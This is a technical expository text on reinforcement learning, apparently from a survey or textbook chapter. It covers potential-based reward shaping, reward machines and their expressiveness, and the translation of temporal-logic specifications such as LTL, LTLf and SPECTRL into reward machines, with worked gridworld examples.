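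### Choosing the constant

Müller and Kudenko explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* why a constant matters to Q-learning. If every entry in the Q-table starts at Q₀, then the first time the agent tries an action, its entry rises if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. Good shaping should raise the entries for steps to a higher potential and lower the others.

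One experiment used a 25-by-25 grid with the optimal values as the potential, so that optimal actions had a shaped reward of 0 and all others a negative one. Q-learning converged quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the Q-values start at 1, even an optimal action lowers its own value, so the agent has to keep trying every action. If they start at −1, a wrong action can raise its own value, and the agent then repeats it.

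Starting values are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. If every ordinary step has the same task reward r, the shift should change the shaped reward on those steps by

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The designer can add b to the reward for each non-terminal step by adding b / (γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential. For example, if each step costs 1 and the value estimates start at 0, then b = 1 cancels the cost. With γ = 0.95, this lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending the episode, however it ends. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when time runs out, so timing out earns the extra 20 too. On a grid with these settings, the agent learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

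The shift also mattered for DQN. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and each step gives a reward of −1. Agents solved it reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies, as the formula predicts. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, and every positive b tested ruined learning.

No constant can separate a fatal ending from a successful one, because both have potential 0. The task reward has to provide the incentive to end in the right place. If potentials are positive, shaping also penalizes any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the agent has to raise the potential by more than about 0.005 in one step to get a positive shaping reward.

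### Critics, time limits and normalisation

PPO learns by comparing what happened with what its critic expected. Suppose the critic's estimate with shaping is V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is its estimate without shaping. The error that drives the update is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic had learned this correction exactly, every Φ would cancel and shaping would make no difference to PPO. Shaping therefore helps or harms learning only when the critic has not learned the correction. In the MiniGrid experiment, the critic could not learn it exactly, because its input covered only the agent's surroundings while Φ depended on the agent's position on the full map. Khabibullaev and Dandekar name this as one possible cause of the unexplained loops.

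When a time limit ends an episode, the guarantee no longer holds exactly if the last state keeps its potential. The last state kept its potential in the MiniGrid experiment, but after 324 steps that potential had a weight of only 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04, in the return. After 50 steps the weight would be 0.61. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes its effect on the return, but if potentials are negative, it also gives the agent a positive reward when time runs out.

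Reward normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their scale. A fixed divisor would be harmless, but if the divisor changes between the step on which the agent enters a state and the step on which it leaves, the shaping reward added on entry and the amount subtracted on exit no longer cancel exactly. Large shaping rewards can also increase the divisor and so shrink the normalised task reward. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and, where appropriate, normalising them separately.

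### A humanoid that learns to run

Many robotics projects use direct shaping, which rewards a desirable quantity on every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) compares direct shaping with potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. Policies trained with PPO controlled ten leg joints, and the robot had to run and turn at commanded speeds. The shaping terms encouraged an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m and regular, symmetrical leg positions. One group of agents received these terms directly as rewards, another received them as potentials, and a third had no shaping.

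The groups trained with potential-based shaping, with direct shaping and without shaping reached similar performance. Potential-based shaping gave a slightly higher return slightly sooner. Its results were also more consistent, with a variance between ten runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping.

Direct shaping also had a stronger effect on the final behaviour than potential-based shaping. Its agents ran with an average body height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the designer's guess of 0.60 m. Agents given the same guess as a potential averaged 0.639 m. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, potential-based shaping was far less sensitive to the changes than direct shaping. A large direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body leans and sways. For this robot, the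 main benefit of potentials was that the weights needed less careful tuning.

The shaping in this experiment did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found that using γ in the shaping formula made learning unstable, so they dropped it and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), though PPO still discounted by γ = 0.99. This equals proper potential-based shaping plus a direct shaping reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) on every step, which may be too small to matter much in practice.

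### Where potentials come from

Distance to the goal is easy to compute on a grid, but shortest-path distance requires a map. Designers can also base the potential on the number of subgoals completed, or derive it automatically from a reward machine. However, *RECREG* (2026) reports that one such automatic method slightly destabilised learning in a gridworld with a safety rule and led to a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the agent settled on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

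The potential can also come from the agent's own value estimates, which require no knowledge of the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set each state's potential to η times its highest current Q-value. They proved that tabular learning converges if η is positive but below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. In their tests on 40 Atari games, the best overall η was about 2, well above this limit, so the proof does not explain the improvement over no shaping. They also compared the best of six η values for each game with no shaping, which favours their method.

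More accurate value estimates do not necessarily make shaping work better. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PPO in a trading game whose optimal values are known exactly. Over five pairs of runs, shaping with these values as the potential raised the average payoff by only 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain. Even with this ideal potential, shaping made the reward per step noisier, increasing its standard deviation by about 75%.

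Pretrained models can now also supply potentials. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko give pairs of camera images to a vision-language model and ask it which image is closer to a goal described in words. They train a network on the answers and use its score as the potential, scaled to between 0 and 0.9 so that it stays below the goal reward of 1.

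Müller and Kudenko tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks. The model's answers were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. Shaping still improved on the task reward alone in every task, though only slightly where the answers were no better than chance. Adding the learned score directly to the reward led to worse policies in three of the five main tasks. They also replaced the model with a labeller that was always wrong. The agents started slowly but still learned the task, as one would hope from the theorem.

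It is less clear whether the theorem applies here. The method keeps updating the potential and recomputes the shaping rewards of stored steps. Bahrpeyma points out that if the method recomputes only the potential of the state the agent enters, the sum no longer telescopes. If it recomputes both potentials, the agent faces a series of different shaped tasks, which the proof for changing potentials does not cover.

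Language models can judge progress from text. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked pretrained models which of two partial attempts at a household or science task had got further. The models were right 92.5% of the time on average. Their accuracy fell to 74.7% when they had to place an attempt on a list of milestones taken from one successful expert attempt at each task. The researchers used these placements as potentials to train language agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method without a critic that compares several attempts at the same task. Success rates improved in every configuration tested.

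In this method, Zhao and colleagues deliberately give up part of the guarantee. The shaping formula uses γ, but the return discounts by γρ. When ρ is below 1, the sum no longer telescopes, so the potentials of later states stay in the return. With ρ = 1, shaping would give the agent no information about the progress it makes between the current step and the end of the episode. Zhao and colleagues also leave the final potential in the return, so a failed attempt that got far earns partial credit.

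Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, shape rewards using a language model's score for progress on the current subgoal. They present a proof that this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and check it on a three-state task, where the result held even with very large misleading potentials. But they switched shaping off in their only training experiment because calling the model at every step was too slow, so the experiment provides no evidence about how shaping affects learning speed.

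Their formula also has a problem when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up a key and the score for "get the key" reaches 1. The next subgoal is "open the door", for which the same state scores 0.1. The formula adds γ × 1 to the reward when the agent enters the state but subtracts only 0.1 when it leaves, so most of the added reward stays in the return. The two terms cancel as usual if the formula scores the state against the new subgoal as soon as the agent enters it.

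## What a reward machine is and what it can express

Reward shaping starts from an existing task reward. In the coffee task, that reward has to depend on whether the agent fetched coffee first. A reward machine runs alongside the environment and tracks this by changing its own state when relevant events happen. It outputs a reward that depends on that state.

### The parts of the definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a set of propositions, which are named events that are true or false at each step. In the office gridworld, these are coffee, mail, office, decoration and the marked locations A, B, C and D. A labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the set of propositions that are true after a step. This set is empty for most steps in the office gridworld.

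Given the propositions, a reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial machine state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode (F is empty if the task never ends);
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the current one is u and the true propositions are σ;
- a reward output δᵣ.

Because the labelling function L is separate from the machine, a designer can reuse the coffee reward machine in another building by changing only L. The definition assumes that L is always correct, but real detectors make mistakes.

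A simple reward machine outputs a number that depends on the machine state and the true propositions. A full reward machine outputs a reward function r(s, a, s′) for each machine state, and the agent gets that function's value for the step it just took. Simple machines are enough for the office tasks, but the cheetah robot needs a full one. Its penalty grows with the square of the force on its joints, which varies continuously, so no finite list of numbers could cover it. Every simple machine can be rewritten as a full one with the same machine states.

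### One delivery and one failure

The machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (has coffee), and one terminal state.

| Machine state | True propositions | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | coffee, without decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | office, without decoration | terminal | 1 |
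| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent starts at (4, 6) and steps left to the coffee at (3, 6). The labelling function returns {coffee}, so the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and outputs 0. The agent then steps back to (4, 6) and down to (4, 5). No proposition is true after either step, so the machine stays in u₁ and outputs 0 both times. Next, the agent steps down into the office at (4, 4). The labelling function returns {office}, so the machine moves to the terminal state and outputs 1.

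Now suppose the agent walks straight down from (4, 6). Its second step also takes it from (4, 5) into the office, and the labelling function again returns {office}. But the machine is still in u₀, where this label changes nothing, so the reward is 0 and the episode continues. If the agent then steps onto a decoration, the machine moves to the terminal state and the episode ends with a return of 0.

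### Back to an ordinary MDP

The coffee reward becomes Markovian if the state is the pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state. Taking action a in (s, u) leads to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the new machine state is then δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The reward also depends only on the current pair, the action and s′. The pairs are therefore the states of an ordinary MDP, called the product of the environment and the machine. In the office, this product has 216 non-terminal states, the same number as when the "has coffee" entry is added to the environment state by hand.

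A policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so any standard algorithm applies and keeps its guarantees. Q-learning, for instance, only needs a table with entries Q(s, u, a). *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that an optimal policy on the product needs no further memory. In the environment alone, this policy has a finite memory, which is the machine state.

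The agent must receive the machine state as input. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested this on a grid where the agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order. A monitor similar to a reward machine computed the rewards. Agents that received the monitor's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes. Agents without it failed to learn the task reliably, because the same step onto C sometimes led toward the goal and sometimes ended in failure.

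### Is this only a memory variable?

As a description of the task, a reward machine is just an elaborate way to add a memory variable to the state. The "has coffee" entry and the two-state machine define the same MDP, and a learner that treats u as one more input gains only that memory from the machine.

But a learner can also read the machine's transitions, which a memory variable alone does not provide. After each real step, it can look up the reward and next machine state that the step would have produced from every other machine state. For example, when the agent steps from (4, 5) into the office without coffee, the table above shows that the same step from u₁ would have ended the episode with a reward of 1. With α = 0.5 and entries that start at 0, Q-learning can therefore raise its entry for "down from (4, 5) with coffee" to 0.5 before the agent has ever fetched coffee.

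The method works only if the environment would have behaved the same way in the other machine state. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery task where this fails. When the agent collects a box, the box disappears from its cell. If the agent later walks over that cell, nothing happens, and the learner would wrongly conclude that walking there before collecting the box would also have done nothing. In such tasks the learner can use the method only for machine states that are still reachable from the current one. The problem doesn't arise in the office example because the coffee never runs out.

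### Loops, alternatives, prohibitions and free order

The cheetah's lap task is a loop that needs only two machine states, one for running to point B and one for running back to point A. Reaching B switches the machine to the second state, and reaching A switches it back and adds 1000 to the reward. The machine has no terminal state, so the robot can run laps until time runs out.

A reward machine expresses alternatives in the conditions on its transitions, which can be any logical combination of propositions. To reward an agent for bringing either coffee or mail, the designer changes the condition for leaving u₀ to "coffee or mail". If the rest of the task depends on which item the agent picked up, the machine needs a separate state for each item.

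A reward machine expresses a prohibition as a transition to a terminal state without a reward, as with the decorations. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a stricter prohibition in a simulated box of moving coloured balls. The agent must touch a red, a green and a blue ball in that order, and touching a ball of any other colour on the way ends the attempt, so every machine state has a transition to failure for the wrong colours.

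A machine can also leave the order of subtasks open. If the agent has to bring both coffee and mail, the ordinary machine states are "neither", "coffee", "mail" and "both", with one path through "coffee" and another through "mail". The agent can then learn to fetch whichever is closer first. A policy sketch, an earlier way to describe tasks, is a fixed sequence of subgoals, so a sketch for building a bridge has to specify whether iron or wood comes first, even though either order works.

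### How combined objectives multiply the states

The four states in the coffee-and-mail task are the combinations of two yes-or-no facts. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a general operation for combining machines, called parallel composition, which *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) also uses. The designer writes a separate machine for each objective, and parallel composition combines them. With two machines, a state of the combined machine is a pair (u₁, u₂), and an event moves each machine that has a transition for it. The combined machine outputs 1 when both machines have reached a terminal state.

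This keeps each module simple, but the numbers of states multiply when the modules are combined. One of the coloured-ball tasks is to touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, and the pairs can overlap in any way. A machine for one pair has three states, including the finished one, so the combined machine has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A fourth pair would make it 81. But prohibitions that end the episode add no ordinary states.

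If N single-step subtasks can be completed in any order, the reward machine needs a state for each subset of completed subtasks, or 2ᴺ states in total. Ten subtasks need 1,024 states, and the agent may have to compare up to 10! (about 3.6 million) orders.

Levina and colleagues let the designer write a short machine with a counter for the remaining boxes. The agent can't learn from it directly because one machine state stands for several stages of the task. A program therefore expands the machine first. To keep learning manageable, the agent learns one policy for reaching each box and one for reaching the delivery station. A separate rule chooses the next box based on the expected number of steps to finish.

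In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues let one machine call another, much as a program calls a subroutine. In their Minecraft-like world, the machine for making a book calls the machines for making paper and leather. A machine may not call itself, even indirectly, so every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine. Hierarchies therefore can't express any additional tasks, but they can be much smaller, since the number of states in the flat machine can grow exponentially with the number of levels in the hierarchy.

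### Exactly which rewards fit

A full reward machine can express any Markovian reward function with one machine state, which always outputs that function. Simple machines can't always do this. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) points out that a simple machine needs a proposition that singles out a particular cell to give a reward there. The paper replaces propositions with conditions on the environment state, such as a range for a coordinate.

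For non-Markovian rewards, Toro Icarte and colleagues give an exact condition. The reward may depend on the history only through which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. A regular expression is a pattern built from single steps by sequence, choice and repetition. A successful coffee delivery, for example, matches this pattern:

1. any number of steps without coffee or a decoration;
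2. a step to the coffee;
3. any number of steps without the office or a decoration;
4. a step into the office.

Many statements in temporal logic describe patterns of this kind, so software can translate them into reward machines.

A reward machine cannot count without a limit. Suppose the agent should get a reward for visiting A some number of times and then B the same number of times. Donnelly and colleagues note that a reward machine can handle any one fixed number, but no single machine can handle all of them. A machine with ten states, for example, must be in the same state after at least two of the eleven histories with 0 to 10 visits to A. Suppose these are the histories with three and seven visits. If the agent then visits B three times, the machine outputs the same rewards in both cases, although the agent has completed the task only in the first.

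A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit by using one state for each count. Two states are even enough to track whether the number of visits is odd or even, with no limit on that number. If episodes have a step limit, the counts are limited too, so in principle a finite machine is always enough, but its size is a problem. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) used an office task in which the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item and delivers everything. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counts. The researchers had to write complex programs to generate these machines, and found the results hard to check.

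Reward machines also can't output random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task where the ore's value varies with its purity and the market. It extends the machines to output probability distributions instead of fixed numbers.

### Adding counters or a stack

Bester and colleagues add counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. With two counters, the office task needs only three ordinary machine states, for collecting mail, making coffee and delivering.

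*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, which is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. Each transition and its reward depend on the machine state, which propositions are true, and the top symbol of the stack. The transition can replace that symbol with any string of symbols, including an empty one.

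In their main example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return along the same path. On the way out, the machine adds each move to the stack. If the agent goes up, up and right, then "right" is on top when it reaches the treasure, so the first move back must be left. The machine then removes "right", which uncovers "up", so the next move must be down, and so on until the stack is empty. A finite machine would need to distinguish all possible paths, and ten moves can produce up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) of them.

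A pushdown reward machine can express any task that corresponds to a deterministic context-free language, a class that includes nested structures such as matching brackets. This is strictly more than ordinary reward machines or machines with one counter can express. Machines with two or more counters can carry out any computation.

The extra memory makes learning harder because the full stack becomes part of the agent's state. With four symbols and at most ten moves, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train agents that see only the top k symbols. For k = 1 there are five possibilities, including the empty stack, and in the maze the top symbol is enough for the agent to choose its way back.

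They compared both kinds of agent on mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned all three, while the agent that saw the full stack learned only the smallest. A counter-based agent also learned only the smallest, but this comparison is less informative. That agent's machine had to encode the whole path as one number, which took so many operations that episodes probably hit the time limit.

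Hiding part of the stack can also make the best policy unreachable, since the agent again lacks relevant facts about the past. In one test, agents had to request the right amount of soap for one to five paint stains, and the stack held one symbol per stain. Agents that could see more symbols did better, and only the agent that could see all five behaved optimally.

Varricchione and colleagues tested whether a neural network with its own memory could replace the stack. They used a version of the coloured-ball world in which the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then reproduce, in reverse order, whether each number was odd or even. PPO with the pushdown machine learned the task on both maps. PPO with a recurrent network, which can carry information from step to step, improved on the smaller map but remained unreliable, and made no progress on the larger one. The recurrent agent had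 a harder task because it had to learn from the rewards what to remember, whereas the designer had already built this into the machine.

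## Translating formal specifications into reward machines

The coffee machine has only three states, so a designer can easily write it by hand. Longer tasks need larger machines, which are easier to get wrong. Many designers also know other notations for sequences of events, such as regular expressions and the temporal logics that engineers use to verify hardware and software. Camacho and colleagues propose translating all these notations into reward machines, so that one learning algorithm works for all of them. A designer can then combine rewards written in different notations in one machine.

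The designer supplies a list of pairs (r : φ), where r is a reward and φ is a formula over the propositions. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards whose formulas are true of the history so far.

### Formulas about sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. "Next φ" is true if φ is true one step later. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is true now or later and φ is true at every step before then. These operators can also be used to define "eventually φ", which means that φ is true now or later, and "always φ", which means that φ is true now and at every later step.

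Camacho and colleagues illustrate the operators in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft. The agent collects materials such as wood and iron, uses buildings such as a factory, and has to watch out for zombies.

| Task | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoid zombies | always (not near_zombie) |
| Stay in the shed at night | always (if is_night then at_shelter) |
| Make a bridge: collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory | eventually (got_wood and eventually used_factory) and eventually (got_iron and eventually used_factory) |

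The shed formula requires the agent to be back in the shed before dark, because the formula becomes false if night falls while the agent is outside. A designer who meant "go to the shed when night falls" has written the wrong formula, and a correct translation into a machine will preserve the mistake.

The bridge formula matches the task. It allows the agent to use the factory once after getting wood and again after getting iron, but the later of the two visits always comes after the agent has collected both materials.

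LTL was designed for infinite sequences, whereas a reward has to depend on a finite history. LTL over finite traces (LTLf) has the same syntax but applies to sequences with a last step, which a formula can refer to as "final". Past-time LTL (PLTL) instead describes earlier steps, using operators such as "yesterday", "since" and "sometime in the past", which suits rewards well because they depend on what has already happened.

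LTLf can't express every pattern that a finite machine can recognise. For example, it can't express that the number of visits to A is even. Regular expressions can, and they also handle loops. In one of the Minecraft-like tasks, the agent repeatedly fills a bag with gems, delivers it to the shed and fetches an empty bag.

### From formulas to a machine

The translation has two steps. First, software turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which is like a reward machine but has accepting states instead of rewards. The automaton is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula.

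Second, the automata run in parallel, like the reward machines in parallel composition. After each step, the combined machine adds up the rewards of all formulas whose automata are in accepting states.

Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives the same reward as the original list of formulas after every possible history. This holds because each automaton accepts exactly the histories that satisfy its formula, and the machine and the list add up the same rewards.

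Here too, combining automata with m₁, …, mₙ states gives a machine with at most m₁ × … × mₙ states. The machine needs at most 2ⁿ different reward outputs, one for each set of formulas that can be true together.

The first step can take much more computation because, for LTLf and PLTL, the size of the automaton can be double-exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) states is already about 4 billion for n = 5. Roughly, one exponential comes from the possible combinations of subformulas that still have to come true, and the other from tracking every combination that the history leaves open. Camacho and colleagues note that existing translation tools still work well in practice.

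### Wood and iron in either order

The bridge formula has two halves joined by "and". The automaton for the wood half has three states: 0 (no wood yet), 1 (wood collected) and 2 (factory used after collecting wood). The automaton for the iron half is the same, with iron in place of wood. The software checks the whole formula by running both automata and accepts when both are in state 2.

This gives nine combined states, and the agent can reach all of them. In the table, the first number in each pair is the wood automaton's state and the second is the iron automaton's.

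| What the agent still has to do | Combined states |
|---|---|
| Collect both materials, then use the factory | (0, 0) |
| Collect iron, then use the factory | (1, 0), (2, 0) |
| Collect wood, then use the factory | (0, 1), (0, 2) |
| Use the factory | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| Nothing | (2, 2) |

The agent reaches (2, 0) if it goes to the factory with only wood. This completes the wood half but brings the agent no closer to the goal than (1, 0). In both states it still needs to get iron and then visit the factory, and that visit would complete the wood half anyway. Software can merge states that lead to the same outcomes, which leaves the five that a designer would probably draw by hand: nothing collected, wood, iron, both, and done.

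The merger works because only the complete formula earns a reward. If the designer listed the two halves as separate pairs, each with its own reward, the agent would get a reward in (2, 0) but not in (1, 0), and the machine would have to keep those two states separate. The agent could then also earn a reward by taking only wood to the factory.

### Why the office formula needs an extra clause

The bridge formula still has a flaw as a reward, because once the agent has used the factory with both materials, every longer history also satisfies the formula and the machine gives the reward again at every step. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted return from completing the bridge is 10 instead of 1, unless the episode ends there. For "always avoid zombies", rewarding the agent on every step until the first encounter may be what the designer wants.

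For the coffee task, Camacho and colleagues add a clause that prevents repeated payment. Their LTLf formula has three parts:

- always (not decoration);
- eventually (coffee and eventually office);
- always (if coffee, then always (office exactly when final)).

The third part requires that the last step of the history is the first time the agent is in the office after getting coffee. If the agent delivers the coffee, walks out and comes back, the history no longer meets this requirement.

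| Latest step | Reward without the third part | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gets coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Enters the office | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the office | 1 | 0 |
| Enters the office again | 1 | 0 |

After the agent leaves the office, that visit is no longer the last step in the history, so the third part is false from then on. A visit to the office before the agent has coffee does not make it false.

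The PLTL version expresses the condition looking back from the present. The agent is in the office now, has had coffee at some point, has never touched a decoration, and has never been in the office with coffee before. The hand-written coffee machine doesn't need the last requirement because the episode ends on delivery.

### Tasks without an end

Some tasks never end, such as a patrol robot's task of visiting A infinitely often. No finite history can show whether the robot succeeds, because it may return to A forever or never again. "Always avoid zombies" is easier to handle, since a finite history can at least show that the agent has failed. Camacho and colleagues cover this kind of formula, called safe, as well as co-safe formulas, which a finite history can show to be true.

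For the rest of LTL, the automaton has to accept or reject infinite sequences. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses a type of Büchi automaton, which accepts a sequence if its run passes through accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for a formula with several recurring goals can have several sets of accepting states, and the run then has to visit every set infinitely often.

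In tasks such as "eventually keep the pendulum upright forever", no event marks the moment after which the pendulum will never fall again. The automaton therefore lets the agent guess that this moment has come by taking an extra action, which moves the automaton into its second part. If the pendulum falls later, the guess was wrong and the attempt doesn't count as a success.

The agent gets a reward for visiting an accepting set that it has not yet visited in the current round. If the agent has to visit both A and B infinitely often, it gets a reward at A, the next at B, and the next when it returns to A, so waiting at A earns only one reward.

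To choose its direction, the robot needs to know which place comes next. Hasanbeig and colleagues argue that the automaton's state always determines the next place. That seems doubtful if the automaton records only the latest event, because a robot in the corridor between A and B would be in the same automaton state whichever place it visited last. Adding the remaining sets to the agent's state would solve the problem.

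### How discounting can favour the wrong policy

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that Q-learning with this reward finds a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, provided the discount is suitably chosen.

Suppose the robot has to visit A infinitely often and gets a reward of 1 per visit. On a safe route, it reaches A every tenth step, forever. On a risky route, it tries to visit A every step, but each attempt has a 5% chance of dropping it into a hole it can't leave. The risky route violates the specification with probability 1, since the robot eventually falls in.

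| Discount factor γ | Value of the safe route | Value of the risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.995 | 19.6 | 17.4 |

The safe route is better only when γ is above about 0.994. If the chance of falling were 0.01% per attempt, γ would have to be above about 0.99999. The designer can't be sure that γ is high enough without knowing the probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn.

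Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only on steps that earn a reward, so that the long walk between visits doesn't reduce the return. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route is then worth 10 and the risky one 6.6. But if the best available route satisfied the specification with probability 0.6 and earned nothing otherwise, it would be worth only 6, and the agent would again prefer the risky route, which is certain to fail.

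A better reward machine can't remove this problem in general. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no reward machine with discounted rewards preserves the best policies in every environment, even for the formula "eventually reach the goal". For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a policy that always reaches the goal on the twentieth step is worth 0.14, while one that reaches it on the first step half the time and otherwise fails is worth 0.5. The proof doesn't require the machine to be finite, so it also covers other rewards that depend on the history.

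One alternative is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. The same paper shows that suitable reward machines then exist for reaching a goal and for safety, but not for "infinitely often b" if the machine reads only propositions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) overcomes this limit by using machines that also read the environment's states and actions. Its translation preserves the best policies for every LTL formula.

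*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) takes another approach and builds discounting into the logic, so a formula has a numerical value instead of being true or false. If all the formula's operators use the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce that value exactly. This removes the mismatch between formula and reward, but the designer has to accept the discounted formula as the goal.

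### Which objectives a learner can guarantee

Even when a reward matches the formula perfectly, the agent may need more or less experience to learn from it. To study how much, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use the standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning criterion. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and this must hold in every environment.

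They prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. For example, "a is true now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always stay safe" are not.

A task with three states shows why. The agent starts in g and must reach h. With probability p, one action leads to h and the other to a dead end, q. Otherwise, either action leaves the agent in g. The agent can't distinguish the two actions until one of them moves it out of g.

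Always choosing the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, because the agent can keep trying forever. Always choosing the wrong one fails with probability 1. But in N samples, the chance of seeing any move out of g is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To be right with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 when p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is always enough. This is true even if the learner has a simulator in which it can try any action in any state.

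A time limit removes the difficulty. If the agent had only 100 steps to reach h, a p of one in a million would change its chance of success by at most about 0.0001, which the learner could ignore.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every non-finitary formula. For each one, they find a sequence of events that would satisfy the formula if repeated forever but can still turn into a failure after any number of repetitions, or the reverse. They also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives. As p fell, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a near-optimal policy reliably.

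The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in every environment. A designer who knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities can still get a guarantee. Tasks with a fixed step limit, which include many in this field, are also finitary. But they can be awkward to write in LTL, because "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 terms.

### SPECTRL

A more compact language for finite tasks is SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed for robot control. It has four constructions: "achieve b", "φ ensuring b", "φ₁; φ₂" (first one task, then the other) and "φ₁ or φ₂". A robot that has to visit q and then p without hitting an obstacle O or running out of fuel gets the specification

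achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) proves that SPECTRL can express every finitary specification.

A compiler turns the specification into a task monitor, which resembles a reward machine but also has registers that store real numbers. In the example, two registers record how close the robot came to q and p, as 1 minus the distance. The other two record its smallest distance from the obstacle and its lowest fuel level. The final reward is the smallest of the four numbers. If they are 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.5, the reward is 0.2, and the robot can raise it only by staying further from the obstacle.

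The robot counts as having reached q anywhere within a distance of 1, but a closer approach gives a better score. The monitor therefore lets the agent choose when to count q as reached. The agent can accept a poor score and move on, or spend more time getting closer.

SPECTRL also adds shaping automatically. It rewards an unfinished attempt for the number of subtasks completed and for progress on the next one, but always less than a finished attempt. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if one attempt scores higher than another without shaping, it still does with shaping. In deterministic environments, this preserves the best policy. The guarantee is weaker than the one for potential-based shaping, because when outcomes are random, policies are compared by their average scores, and shaping can change the order of those averages even though it keeps the order of individual attempts.

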